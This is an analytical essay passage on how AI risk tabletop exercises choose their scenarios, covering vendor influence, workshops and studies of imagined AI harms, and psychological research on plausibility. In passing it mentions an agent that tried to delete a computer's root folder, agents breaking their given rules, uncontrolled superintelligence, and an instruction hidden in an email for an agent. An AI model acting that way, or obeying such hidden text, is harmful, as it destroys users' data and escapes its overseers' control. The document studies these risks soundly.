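The clearest case of a narrow remedy comes from an exercise the U.S. Army sponsored on April 27, 2026. The Army brought 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon, from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. The Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) gives the purpose as speeding up the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defense. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organization, helped design and moderate the exercise.

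In the scenario, an enemy in a future Indo-Pacific crisis uses AI to attack Army networks faster than human defenders can respond. The organizers asked the executives to identify existing AI tools that could give the Army a decisive advantage. This setup left no room for answers that relied on human defenders or new technology, and the executives were especially unlikely to recommend that the Army buy less AI. They were also asked to consider the Army's patchwork of old and new networks, which makes such tools hard to use. They could address both problems without considering that a defensive agent might mistake a working network for a compromised one and shut it down in the middle of a battle.

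The Army chose the question and said openly what it wanted, so it would be unfair to conclude that the vendors captured the exercise. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, left with 19 takeaways, none of which was a specific product. The narrow question still had quick consequences, because the Army intended to begin trials of promising tools within 30 to 90 days. An earlier exercise, with about 15 chief executives in September 2025, had launched a program that included agents to automate parts of the Army's budgeting.

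The exercises compare as follows:

| Exercise | Cause of harm | Victim | Remedy | Is the supplier at fault? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CISA, 2024 | Cyberattack | Operators of an AI system | Shared information, joint response | Not among the objectives |
| ANSSI, 2025 | Criminals and a suspected state-backed group | Trading company, airport | Monitoring, vetting suppliers, protecting training data | Partly; the notes raise liability |
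| National AI Centre, 2026 | AI errors, weak oversight | Customers, job applicants, grant funder | Clear accountability, human checks | Facilitators steer away from blame in one scenario |
| Canary Trap | Attackers in two of five scenarios | The client and its customers | Approvals, logs, access limits | Mostly a matter of whether the client vetted it |
| U.S. Army, 2026 | Enemy using AI | Army networks | Existing AI tools | Not among the problems set |

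Five exercises are far too few for statistics, and they weren't picked at random. But the causes of harm they chose don't divide neatly between vendors and everyone else. The two national cyber agencies chose attackers as the cause, and the body that advises businesses on governance chose bad governance. Public authors can also have reasons to be lenient with a supplier. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, for instance, acting against a developer that the state had backed meant admitting a governance failure. If commercial interest matters in these cases, it shows more in the range of remedies than in the cause of the harm.

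### One break-in, two accounts

In October 2026, Cathedral and Anthropic gave very different accounts of the same security test. Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting office, sells AI security tools to government and business. It ran AI agents against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, under a program that invites outsiders to report security flaws. The agents got in through other companies' business software. The fullest account here is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a story in the Washington Post, which had seen a draft of Cathedral's findings.

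Cathedral said it had found a way in within 12 hours and reached meeting notes, salary details and internal chats about advanced models. In its draft, it described this as a wake-up call for American companies and said there was a serious gap between new attack methods and the defenses around the country's most vulnerable technology.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was much smaller. By its account, Cathedral had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records, but not customer conversations with its models, AI system code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking the program's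 rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

Both companies had something to gain. Cathedral sells defenses against the threat it was describing, and Anthropic needs customers to trust it with their data. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He also said that the risk from connected outside software is widespread and difficult, and that Anthropic could have managed it better. His view supports Cathedral's position that the flaw mattered, but it doesn't settle how much the flaw mattered to national security.

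The 12-hour figure shows how one side's framing can spread. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the figure covers only the successful route. Yet it appears in the Chinese headline and in the titles of two English reports, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) and *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

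A scenario author who starts from those headlines will probably write about a very fast attack on a national asset, and the players will discuss stronger defenses. One who starts from Anthropic's statement will write about a contained incident in which the monitoring worked and somebody else's software was to blame. Both could truthfully say they based the scenario on a real event. Both scenarios would have little in common with NovaTrade's week, in which the supplier announces the cause and everybody believes it.

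### What vendors know

Anthropic's account also illustrates the best argument for involving vendors. Only the company had the full logs, so only it could say what its monitoring had flagged and whether anyone else had used the same route. An author who avoids vendors will still depend on them for most of what is known about how AI systems fail in use, but will learn it later from press releases.

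Vendors also know which attacks are technically feasible. A civil servant could easily invent a poisoned camera system that no engineer would recognize as realistic, and the players would waste time on it. Some findings also require vendors to take part. CISA could not have learned whom to call at OpenAI by consulting a panel of professors. Kyle Wilhoit of Palo Alto Networks told Axios that the 2024 exercise let participants discuss current threats and imagine future ones, the kind of discussion one hopes for from people with access to incident data.

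However, outsiders often can't check this knowledge, and it comes from a biased sample. A security firm learns about the failures that clients pay it to investigate. A developer learns about those that its monitoring can detect or that customers report. Both could be honest and still have no record of the insurer's deleted court files. Vendors' knowledge is a good reason to have them supply facts and correct technical errors. It is a weaker reason to let them choose the question, since someone can know how a system works without knowing which of its effects on customers or staff matter most.

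### An analogy from medicine

No study seems to have measured vendor bias in AI exercises directly. A direct test would give the same brief to authors with and without something to sell, then have reviewers compare the causes and remedies in each exercise without knowing who wrote it. Until someone runs that test, the best evidence on whether funding shapes findings comes from other fields, and medicine has studied the question most thoroughly. The evidence below is an analogy, and its numbers don't measure the size of any effect in AI exercises.

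*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed comparisons of drug and device studies with and without industry funding. Industry-sponsored studies reported favorable results for the treatment about 27 percent more often, and favorable conclusions about 34 percent more often. Sloppy methods did not explain the difference, since the sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual checks for bias and better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment).

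A study can be technically sound and still favor its sponsor if the sponsor picks a convenient comparison. Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another and found that the overall result favored the sponsor's drug in 90 percent of the industry-funded trials. As a result, rival companies' trials of the same drugs reached contradictory conclusions. They pointed to choices such as the dose of the competing drug and which patients could enter the trial. Writing the premise of a scenario leaves at least as much room for such choices, and no regulator requires the author to justify them.

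*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri et al., 2018) comes closest to addressing the problem of missing scenarios. It reviewed studies of how companies influence what researchers investigate, and found that industry funding tends to favor questions about products and activities that companies can sell. A treatment that nobody can patent may therefore get few trials, even if researchers run those trials well. Similarly, a cheap precaution for an AI agent, such as requiring a person to approve every deletion, could go untested because no company profits from it.

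The analogy is weaker because tabletop exercises seldom offer two checks that drug trials do. A drug trial counts deaths or symptoms, and other researchers can run an independent trial of the same drug. Without these checks, the sponsor of an exercise probably has more freedom than a drug company, but bias is also much harder to demonstrate.

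## How different authors imagine different AI risks

Researchers have not directly compared vendors with other authors, but they have asked many other groups to imagine how AI could go wrong. The answers differed a lot. Privacy researchers worried about consent, product developers about wrong answers, animal advocates about chickens, and Canadian officials about nuclear war. People's jobs explain some of these differences, but the groups were also answering different questions, which seem to explain at least as much.

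### Thirty experts in Valencia

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a horizon scan on AI agents, for which 30 experts from universities, companies and governments met at the Universitat Politècnica de València in Spain from March 11 to 13, 2026. The lead researcher opened with an overview of the field, using OpenClaw, a personal assistant that acts on its user's behalf, as the example. The experts then split into three groups that stayed the same for all three days. Each group had two facilitators who specialized in security, privacy and how people use computers.

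On the first day, the facilitators asked which uses of AI agents were likely to emerge and what security and privacy issues might arise in them. The second day was about why those issues are hard to solve, and the third about what researchers, developers and policymakers should do. After each session, the facilitators combined the results from the three groups and built the next day's work on the summary. Four themes came out of this:

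- Who is responsible? An agent may combine one company's model with another's tools and a third's data, so it is hard to say who should answer for a mistake.
- What can users consent to? An agent booking a table might give the user's address to one restaurant, fail to get a reservation and move on to the next. The first restaurant still has the address.
- Whom does the agent serve? It might tell someone to get up and move because their vital signs look worrying, or because an insurer wants them to.
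- What happens when things break? One agent's error can spread to others, and an agent that passed its tests may behave differently once it has new tools.

Most of these problems don't require an attacker. This is a little surprising, because the funding came through INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and the cyber agencies in the previous section wrote about attacks. The most likely reason is that the people invited included many who study privacy, where problems often come from a system working as intended.

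The report's 25 authors give a rough idea of who attended the workshop. One works at IBM, one at the Dutch data protection authority, and the other 23 at universities or research institutes, including ten at the host university or an institute it shares. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that the basic concepts of security and privacy research, such as consent and certification, need rethinking for AI agents. They may well be right, but one would also expect this conclusion from security and privacy researchers who spend the last day of a workshop discussing what to research next.

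The opening example may have steered them too. OpenClaw serves one person, and many of the report's illustrations also involve one person and a helpful assistant that books dinner, suggests a run or orders pet supplies. A talk about an agent that processes benefit claims might have drawn more attention to people who never chose to use an agent. Still, the example didn't stop anyone from thinking about other cases, since the report does mention such bystanders and medical and financial agents.

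Nobody can measure the effect of the talk, because all three groups heard it. The groups also worked from a shared summary after the first day, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate workshops. If each group had heard a different example, the organizers could at least have checked whether the first day's lists differed. The report also doesn't give the number of experts who raised each problem, so readers can't tell whether a worry was common or came from one eloquent expert.

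### The people who build agents

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who had worked on the risks of agents their teams were building. The researchers gave them lists of principles and risks, but no scenario. Before the interview, each developer chose the three most worrying of eight principles, such as fairness and accountability, and rated how relevant risks in the AI Risk Atlas catalog were to their product. They later ranked five of the risks they had rated relevant.

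Inaccurate models came up most often, in 19 of the 35 interviews. Sixteen developers mentioned actions that nobody could explain or trace, 14 mentioned leaks of confidential or personal information, and ten mentioned attacks on or damage to the tools and data an agent can reach. Eight worried that an agent would break the rules it had been given. One developer's agent drew the cybersecurity team's attention by trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer. No intruder was involved, and the incident is closer to the insurer's missing records than anything in the CISA or ANSSI scenarios.

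The developers and the Valencia experts agreed that it is hard to trace what an agent did and to decide who is responsible. The experts wanted records that would let regulators, courts and affected users hold someone to account. The developers also wanted to satisfy clients in regulated industries, and one pointed out that a team can't easily fix an output it can't reproduce.

When ranking risks, the developers mostly looked at how each would affect the product. Fourteen considered how well the agent would perform its task, 13 whether people would use it, 12 how bad a failure would be after launch, and 11 whether it would break the law. Job losses and users' privacy were not central concerns. Lee and colleagues contrast this with a survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries, whose biggest worries about AI included jobs and privacy.

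The contrast on privacy is weaker than it sounds, because 14 developers did worry about leaks, though they thought mainly of company files and customer data and less of an agent that learns too much about its own user. The gap on jobs is real, but the interviews were about risks in the developer's own product, and an agent that replaces a clerk is working as intended. Lee and colleagues suggest that a company organized around products has few occasions to discuss such harms. They don't claim that the developers were unaware of them. The study left out developers with no experience of handling risks, who might have named even fewer problems.

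### Officials in Ottawa

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day scenario workshop in Ottawa on March 26, 2025, jointly with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people came, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain how they chose the scenarios, which few authors do.

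They began with three uncertainties about AI in 2030. Progress could follow five paths, from a stall to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. People might or might not be able to control it, and the leading developers might be many, two or one. That makes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which they picked five:

- AI stalls, but people adopt it widely.
- AI is better than people at many tasks but not all.
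- Rivals each control a superintelligence.
- A single company or government controls the only one.
- Nobody controls it.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota favored extreme scenarios because these are harder to handle and governments tend to neglect them. They included controllable superintelligence even though they thought it highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

Each group mostly found the dangers that its scenario pointed to. The group that discussed the stall worried about uneven adoption and about whole economies depending on a few systems, while the group that discussed uncontrolled superintelligence worried about extinction. The main recommendation was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. That may be wise, but the workshop didn't test it, because three of the five scenarios assumed superintelligence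 by 2030 and the participants could hardly have ignored it.

Participants responded differently to two versions of the scenario with a single superintelligence, one controlled by the United States and the other by China. The written scenario described the same technology in both. In the American version, participants debated whether the superintelligence might solve the world's problems, and feared monopolies, a military coup, a nuclear strike by a frightened rival, and the owner's values becoming permanent. In the Chinese version, they identified no benefits, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". The risks they listed included world war, the annexation of Taiwan and total surveillance.

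Surveillance is missing from the list of key risks for the American version, although an American superintelligence would be just as capable of it. Some participants explained that the United States was Canada's ally. The scenario changed one fact, and participants filled in the rest from what they already believed about the two countries. A workshop in Beijing would presumably have produced something closer to the reverse. However, the two discussions may have involved different people, which could explain some of the contrast.

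Participants also raised concerns that aren't in the scenario descriptions, such as people's emotional attachment to AI systems and the loss of skills once machines do all the work. One participant observed that "tech people feel guilty, but intel people just engage with the risks". This is only one person's remark, but it suggests that people from different professions may disagree about how to talk about a risk even when they all accept that it exists.

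### Animal advocates in Warsaw

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play a wargame about advanced AI. Sentient Futures, an organization that wants the future to go well for all sentient beings, wrote the scenario, chose people for their influence over the movement's direction and gave them roles that suited their expertise. The participants played governments, AI developers, meat companies, funders, journalists and animal advocates for four rounds over three hours.

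The game's scenario began in January 2029, with China spreading an AI system for raising caged chickens across its farms and parts of Africa. In the first round, the United States banned cultivated meat, which is grown from cells. After the second round, the organizers announced that American companies had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can.

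The advocates' usual methods worked badly. Large campaigns in Africa had little effect on consumers, who wanted cheap chicken. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over its work for the meat industry. The strike helped until AGI could replace them and the government ordered the company to fire them. Some charities lost their tax-exempt status under pressure from the meat lobby. Food security took priority over animal welfare wherever war or high prices threatened.

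None of the other groups mentioned farm animals among their main findings, so this is a clear case of authors finding a risk because they care about its victims. They also knew their own movement's weak points, such as the tax status of charities, which an AI researcher writing about the future of farming would probably not have thought about.

The organizers adapted the animal wargame from an exercise based on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which the United States and China race to build superhuman AI, and the race remained in the new version. Every run ended with the two countries heading toward war. One participant found it striking that both versions of the game finished the same way, but the game's origin makes this less striking. Sentient Futures describes its forecasting as amateur and the results as a starting point for discussion, and says that next time it would make players spend more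 of their moves on animals. The advocates largely inherited the apparent finding about war from another author, so the findings about charities and strikes are more useful.

### Giving different people the same task

These four groups differed in so many ways that nobody can say what caused the differences in their answers. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) came closer to a fair comparison in *Anticipating Impacts*, though they studied generative AI in the news rather than agents. They paid 156 people in the European Union to each write a story of about 300 words, set five years in the future, in which the technology does harm. A third were ordinary news consumers, a third had worked as journalists, marketers or creative writers, and a third worked in information technology.

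The researchers dropped 20 stories that were off topic and 17 that showed at least two signs of being rushed or written by AI. That left 119, of which 35 were by consumers, 41 by content creators and 43 by developers. They then read the stories, listed the harms and noted which groups had named each one.

| Who named the harm | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| All three groups | Job loss, errors, bias, sensational stories, trouble telling fact from fiction |
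| Only news consumers | Mental harm, copyright problems, tiredness with the news, superficial content |
| Only content creators | A blurred line between journalism and advertising, AI that nobody can explain |
| Only technology developers | Loss of control, hacking, limits on free expression, lack of regulation |

Some of this fits the idea that people imagine harm to themselves or problems they know from work. Consumers wrote about feeling exhausted by the news, and developers wrote about hacking. But only consumers raised copyright, although content creators have more to lose, and only developers raised the integrity of journalists. The labels also separate similar worries. Only developers are listed under "hacking" and only consumers under "cybersecurity", but one of the consumers' cybersecurity stories is about criminals hacking a radio station.

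Chance could also have produced many of the gaps. Suppose one person in 40 in every group would think of a certain harm. The probability that nobody in a group of 41 mentions it is 0.975⁴¹, or about 35 percent. Across groups of 35, 41 and 43 people, the probability that one or two groups mention the harm, but not all three, is about 70 percent. A table of harms by group would then show a difference between professions where none exists. The harms that all three groups named, including job loss, are the safer finding.

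The task also differed between groups. Kieslich and colleagues told consumers to write about a consumer, creators about a creator and developers about a developer, because people in a trial run had struggled to imagine unfamiliar characters. But a developer who writes about a developer may mention hacking because of her own expertise or because of her character's job. To separate the two, some people in each group would have to write about each kind of character. With nine combinations, 119 stories would leave only about 13 for each.

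*Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) kept the question fixed and varied the number of people answering it. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read about algorithms used by American government bodies, rated whether each could harm society and explained why. After removing poor answers, the researchers had 2,560 explanations covering 745 algorithms. They used software to sort the explanations into topics such as privacy and bias. Each additional person, up to five, added more topics on average, but the gains got smaller.

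This is decent evidence that several ordinary people notice more than one does, but it doesn't show that five people find nearly everything. Only a fifth of the algorithms had five usable explanations, and a new example of a privacy problem would not count as a new topic. All the workers also came from the same marketplace and answered the same question, so their answers may have started to repeat while many harms were still unmentioned.

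### When an AI model is the author

Asking a language model costs much less than flying 30 experts to Valencia, but what the model contributes depends on its instructions. In *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), the researchers chose the type of harm and put it into a prompt that asked for a story of about 300 words set in the United States in 2029. The prompt told the model not to propose solutions or let the characters reflect on what had happened. The model made up the people and the plot, but not the type of harm. A method like this can make a known risk vivid, but it can't be expected to find a new one.

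La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, gave the model more freedom. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and prompted GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to list up to five ways that using an AI agent for each task could go wrong. This produced 8,356 scenarios across 209 jobs. The model also rated the severity of the harm in each scenario and classified the agent as helping a worker or replacing one.

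The researchers recruited 45 workers from ten of the jobs to check the scenarios. Each worker rated the plausibility of ten scenarios about their own job, and the average rating was 4.03 out of 5. People in the same job rated the same ten, so the workers saw only 100 different scenarios, about 1 percent of the 8,356. A second AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, rated all of them, with an average of 4.81.

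Mistaken actions by the agent, such as misreading data or giving bad advice, made up 30.6 percent of the scenarios. Another 21.3 percent were about workers losing their skills or no longer checking what the agent does. Four kinds of harm to the organization (failed operations, damaged reputation, financial loss and poor strategy) together made up 24.4 percent. Defective outputs accounted for 8 percent, physical harm for 5.6 percent, discrimination for 4.2 percent, psychological and social harm for 4.1 percent, and job loss for 1 percent. Only eight scenarios involved manipulation by an agent, a problem the Valencia experts discussed at length.

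La Malfa and colleagues warn that these shares describe their collection, not how often things go wrong at work, and that the choice of tasks, the prompt and the model may all have shaped the pattern. The prompt is especially suspect because one of the main conclusions is that risks tend to arise where people and agents meet, and the prompt told the model to consider the agent's interaction with people, along with its technical abilities and wider effects on society.

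The researchers also collected 222 real incidents from public databases and 11 failures from a live test of agents. These led them to add a category for geopolitical and security risks, which included none of the 8,356 generated scenarios. The question is a simpler explanation for this gap than a possible blind spot in the model, because someone who is asked what could go wrong when an agent helps a manager review objectives is unlikely to mention espionage.

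### Are model-written scenarios more alike?

If many authors rely on the same few AI models, separate exercises could have the same gaps, much as Rubel's military organization kept hearing from the same experts. Authors already use models for small tasks. Australia's National AI Centre used AI to generate its scenario concepts, and in Valencia, Jenkins and colleagues used a language model to summarize notes and group similar themes.

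There is some evidence that models repeat themselves. Kieslich and colleagues gave ChatGPT their writing task so that they could recognize cheating, and found that it often produced stories with a very similar structure. However, stories with the same structure can still describe different harms.

La Malfa and colleagues asked workers and Gemini how original the scenarios were. The workers gave them 2.96 out of 5, while Gemini gave them 1.80. For rarity, the workers' score was 3.00 and Gemini's was 1.28. The researchers suspect that Gemini recognized patterns from its training data, whereas workers such as nurses and accountants were meeting many of these ideas for the first time. If so, a model can write useful scenarios for people who know their job well but know little about AI.

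Neither score measures variety across the collection, because the raters judged one scenario at a time. A warning about overreliance might seem fresh to a nurse even if the model had written almost the same warning for 40 other jobs. More than half of the scenarios fell into two categories, but scenarios written by people given 2,078 office tasks might have clustered just as much. In a fair test, reviewers would count the distinct harms in equal numbers of scenarios by people and by models, without knowing which were which. None of these studies did that, and no such blind comparison exists yet for vendors either. GPT-4o mini is also far behind the best models of late 2026, so its scenarios are a poor guide to what those models would write.

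### The author or the question?

Tracing one harm through all of these projects helps separate the effect of who took part from the effect of what they had to imagine. Job loss is a good choice because almost everyone is familiar with it.

| Project | What people (or the model) had to imagine | What became of job loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valencia scan | Security and privacy problems of AI agents | Not one of the four themes |
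| IBM interviews | Risks of the developer's own product | Not a central concern |
| Ottawa workshop | Threats to national security | A source of unrest |
| Warsaw wargame | The future of animal advocacy | Sympathetic tech workers lose their influence |
| European news stories | Harm from generative AI in the news | Named by all three groups |
| Workplace scenarios | Risks of using an agent for one task | 1 percent of scenarios |

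Job loss was absent from the IBM interviews, but technology workers in the European study raised it when asked to write a story about harm in the news. This suggests that the IBM developers left it out more because of the question they were asked than because of their profession. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups worked on different things and the IBM developers were talking to a colleague.

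The wording of the question also affects how people see job loss. Participants in Ottawa feared that AI tools would make unemployed and angry people more dangerous. A trade union would probably start with the lost wages. Both would record job loss as a risk, but the fear of dangerous people would lead to more policing and the concern about wages to income support, although the Ottawa participants suggested some income support too.

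The participants clearly matter too. The idea that China would use superintelligence for surveillance and America would not came from them, since it wasn't in the Ottawa scenario. To estimate how much participants matter, organizers have to keep the scenario fixed and change the people, as RAND has done in some of its exercises. In most exercises the same author picks both the question and the guests, so the two effects are hard to separate. Kieslich and colleagues make a related point by quoting Metcalf and colleagues, who argue that what researchers uncover depends on what they ask, which depends on who is asking.

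It matters to a sponsor whether the choice of guests or the question they are asked limits the findings more. Finding new guests takes time and money, while the same guests could find more risks in an extra hour with a different question. For example, the organizers in Valencia could have asked their 30 experts whom an AI agent might harm without any failure of security or privacy.

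## How plausibility is judged, and when far-fetched scenarios are useful

Asking a better question can produce more risks than organizers can play out in a day. Someone then has to choose among them, and usually drops the ones that sound implausible. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgment since the 1970s and found that people tend to give too much credit to a detailed story and too little to whatever it leaves out. This is a problem for anyone who picks crises by how convincing they sound.

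### Possible, plausible and probable

An event is possible if no known fact rules it out. For example, the insurer's agent cannot delete court files if nobody gave it permission to delete anything. A scenario is plausible if informed people accept that present conditions could lead to it, so plausibility depends partly on who is judging. Probability is a number, such as the share of insurers whose agents will delete court files next year.

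Authors make a scenario more plausible by explaining it, and explanations need detail. But each detail is one more thing that has to come true. Suppose the author of the insurer's exercise writes a story with six steps:

1. An employee asks the agent to tidy the archive.
2. The agent mistakes files under a court order for clutter.
3. It deletes them without asking anyone.
4. The nightly backup overwrites the last good copy.
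5. The court asks for the files that week.
6. The only person who knows about the order is on vacation.

If each step has an 80 percent chance and none affects the others, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. The chance of the first three alone is about 51 percent. A manager would probably find the full version more believable because it explains how a deletion became a disaster, but it is about half as likely as the first three steps alone. If the steps affect each other, the chance of all six can be higher, but never higher than the chance of the least likely step.

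### Why detail persuades

The rule behind this arithmetic is that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone, so P(A and B) ≤ P(B). In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people follow this rule.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an invented woman, Linda, as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and joined antinuclear demonstrations. They then asked 142 students which was more probable: that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer must be wrong, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent chose it. When they asked another group which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56 percent still chose the second. Graduate students who had taken several statistics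 courses rated the probability of each statement on a scale, and 36 percent of them made the same mistake.

The same paper includes a test with scenarios. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chance of events in the following year. One group considered a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other considered a Russian invasion of Poland together with the same suspension. The average estimates were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both, so adding a condition more than tripled the estimate.

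Much of a scenario's plausibility seems to come from a believable cause. Students ranked the statement that a shady businessman had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" as more likely than the statement that he had killed an employee. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive makes an event seem more likely, especially when the motive is reasonable, fairly likely and not obvious. Attackers such as state-backed groups have motives, unlike an agent that misreads an instruction. This may be one reason why attackers appear so often in AI exercises, though nobody seems to have tested it.

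Linda's case has been controversial, partly because some people may take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by having people rate each statement separately, and 82 percent still rated the longer one higher. But in other problems the format matters a lot. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65 percent gave the narrower group the higher figure. Asking "how many of the 100 participants" cut this to 25 percent, and first asking how many were over 55 cut it to 11 percent.

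Researchers who disagreed about such results ran a joint experiment, *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001), to test whether counting people instead of stating probabilities removes the error. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, 2021) repeated it with 1,032 participants. The error appeared again for Linda, even when participants counted people, but not for a second invented person, so the effect is real but depends on the story. Tversky and Kahneman built their problems to produce errors, so their percentages don't show how often people err in ordinary life.

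In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin found that people made fewer errors when paid small amounts for correct answers, and far fewer when they could consult each other, especially in groups of three. They concluded that the fallacy may matter little for real economic decisions.

That result may not carry over to exercises, even though people talk all day in them, because these groups were comparing the two statements side by side. The forecasters in Istanbul saw only one version each, as do the players in most exercises. Managers who hear only the six-step story have nothing to compare it with, so their discussion may just as easily add a seventh step.

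### Imagining an event can make it seem likelier

Playing through a scenario may also change how likely it seems. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did, although neither group had learned anything new about the candidates.

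Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In a study Steven Sherman and colleagues published in 1985, students read about an invented disease on their campus. Imagining the disease made students think they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. An exercise about a hacker might therefore make hacking seem likelier, while one about agents gradually weakening a firm's approval rules might leave the managers more relaxed than before. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI scenarios.

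Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, warn that merely discussing a rare hazard may raise its perceived risk, regardless of the evidence. They cite the biologists who first publicized the hypothetical dangers of recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The public praised the biologists at first. But the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, many people forgot the dangers were hypothetical, and the biologists came to regret having raised them.

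### The missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested what happens when someone leaves branches out.

Some college students saw a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) plus "all other problems". Others saw the same tree with three of the named branches missing. The instructions told both groups that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities. Students then divided 100 starting failures among the branches they saw.

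Anyone who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing failures into "other". Slovic and colleagues give the results, including those for professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average:

| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" if nothing got lost | "Other" they gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
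| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The second group of students saw a tree of reasons a car won't start that left out the battery, and they still put less than a quarter of the failures under "other". In a further study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought starting failures were less common overall.

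Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing failures into "other", compared with 16 percent for students who saw the same shortened tree. With only 16 mechanics, the difference may be partly chance. Still, even with 15 years of experience repairing cars for a living, the mechanics did not account for more than half of what the author had removed.

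Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, treat the effect as established and test three explanations for it. People may fail to think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The right remedy in an exercise depends on the explanation. If players can't think of the missing causes, they need time and colleagues with different backgrounds. If they trust the author too much, it would help to tell them who wrote the scenario and how long it took, for example that a network security specialist wrote it in an afternoon.

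### Many routes to the same place

The evidence so far gives reason to distrust elaborate scenarios, but the paths they leave out are also the best argument for them. A particular story may be very unlikely while the kind of event it represents is fairly likely, because many other stories end the same way.

Suppose the insurer's six-step story has only a 2 percent chance of happening in a given year. The managers would be right to say it probably won't happen. But an agent could also destroy legally protected files because a software update changed its permissions, because two agents each thought the other had kept a copy, or because a fraudster hid an instruction in an email. If there are 30 such routes, each with a 2 percent chance and none affecting the others, the chance that at least one of them happens is:

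1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45 percent

Tversky and Kahneman noticed that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios tend to overrate outcomes that need a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, compared with equally probable ones that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. Most failures of AI agents are probably of the second kind, so an author who picks the most convincing chain of events may underrate them.

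The argument is easy to abuse, because an author can defend any scenario by claiming there are "many other routes". The chance depends on how many routes there really are. With five instead of 30, it drops to about 10 percent. The routes also have to be reasonably separate. If all 30 depend on the same rare software fault, the total could be as low as 2 percent. Anyone making the argument should therefore list the routes and say what they share.

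Shared causes can also make a far-fetched combination of failures much more likely than it looks. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. If each had a one in 100 chance of being out of action, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing all five would be one in ten billion. But the electrical cables that controlled them ran close together, and in 1975 a single fire damaged all five. A year earlier, a reviewer who multiplied the separate probabilities might have rejected that scenario as too unlikely.

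The list of routes also helps an author decide whether one odd story can stand for the rest. If the exercise is about who may switch off the agent, almost any of the 30 routes will do, since the insurer needs an answer in every case. If it is about scanning emails for hidden instructions, only the fraudster's route is relevant, so the probability of that route matters. Pandemic planners use similar reasoning when they choose a bad case over the most likely one.

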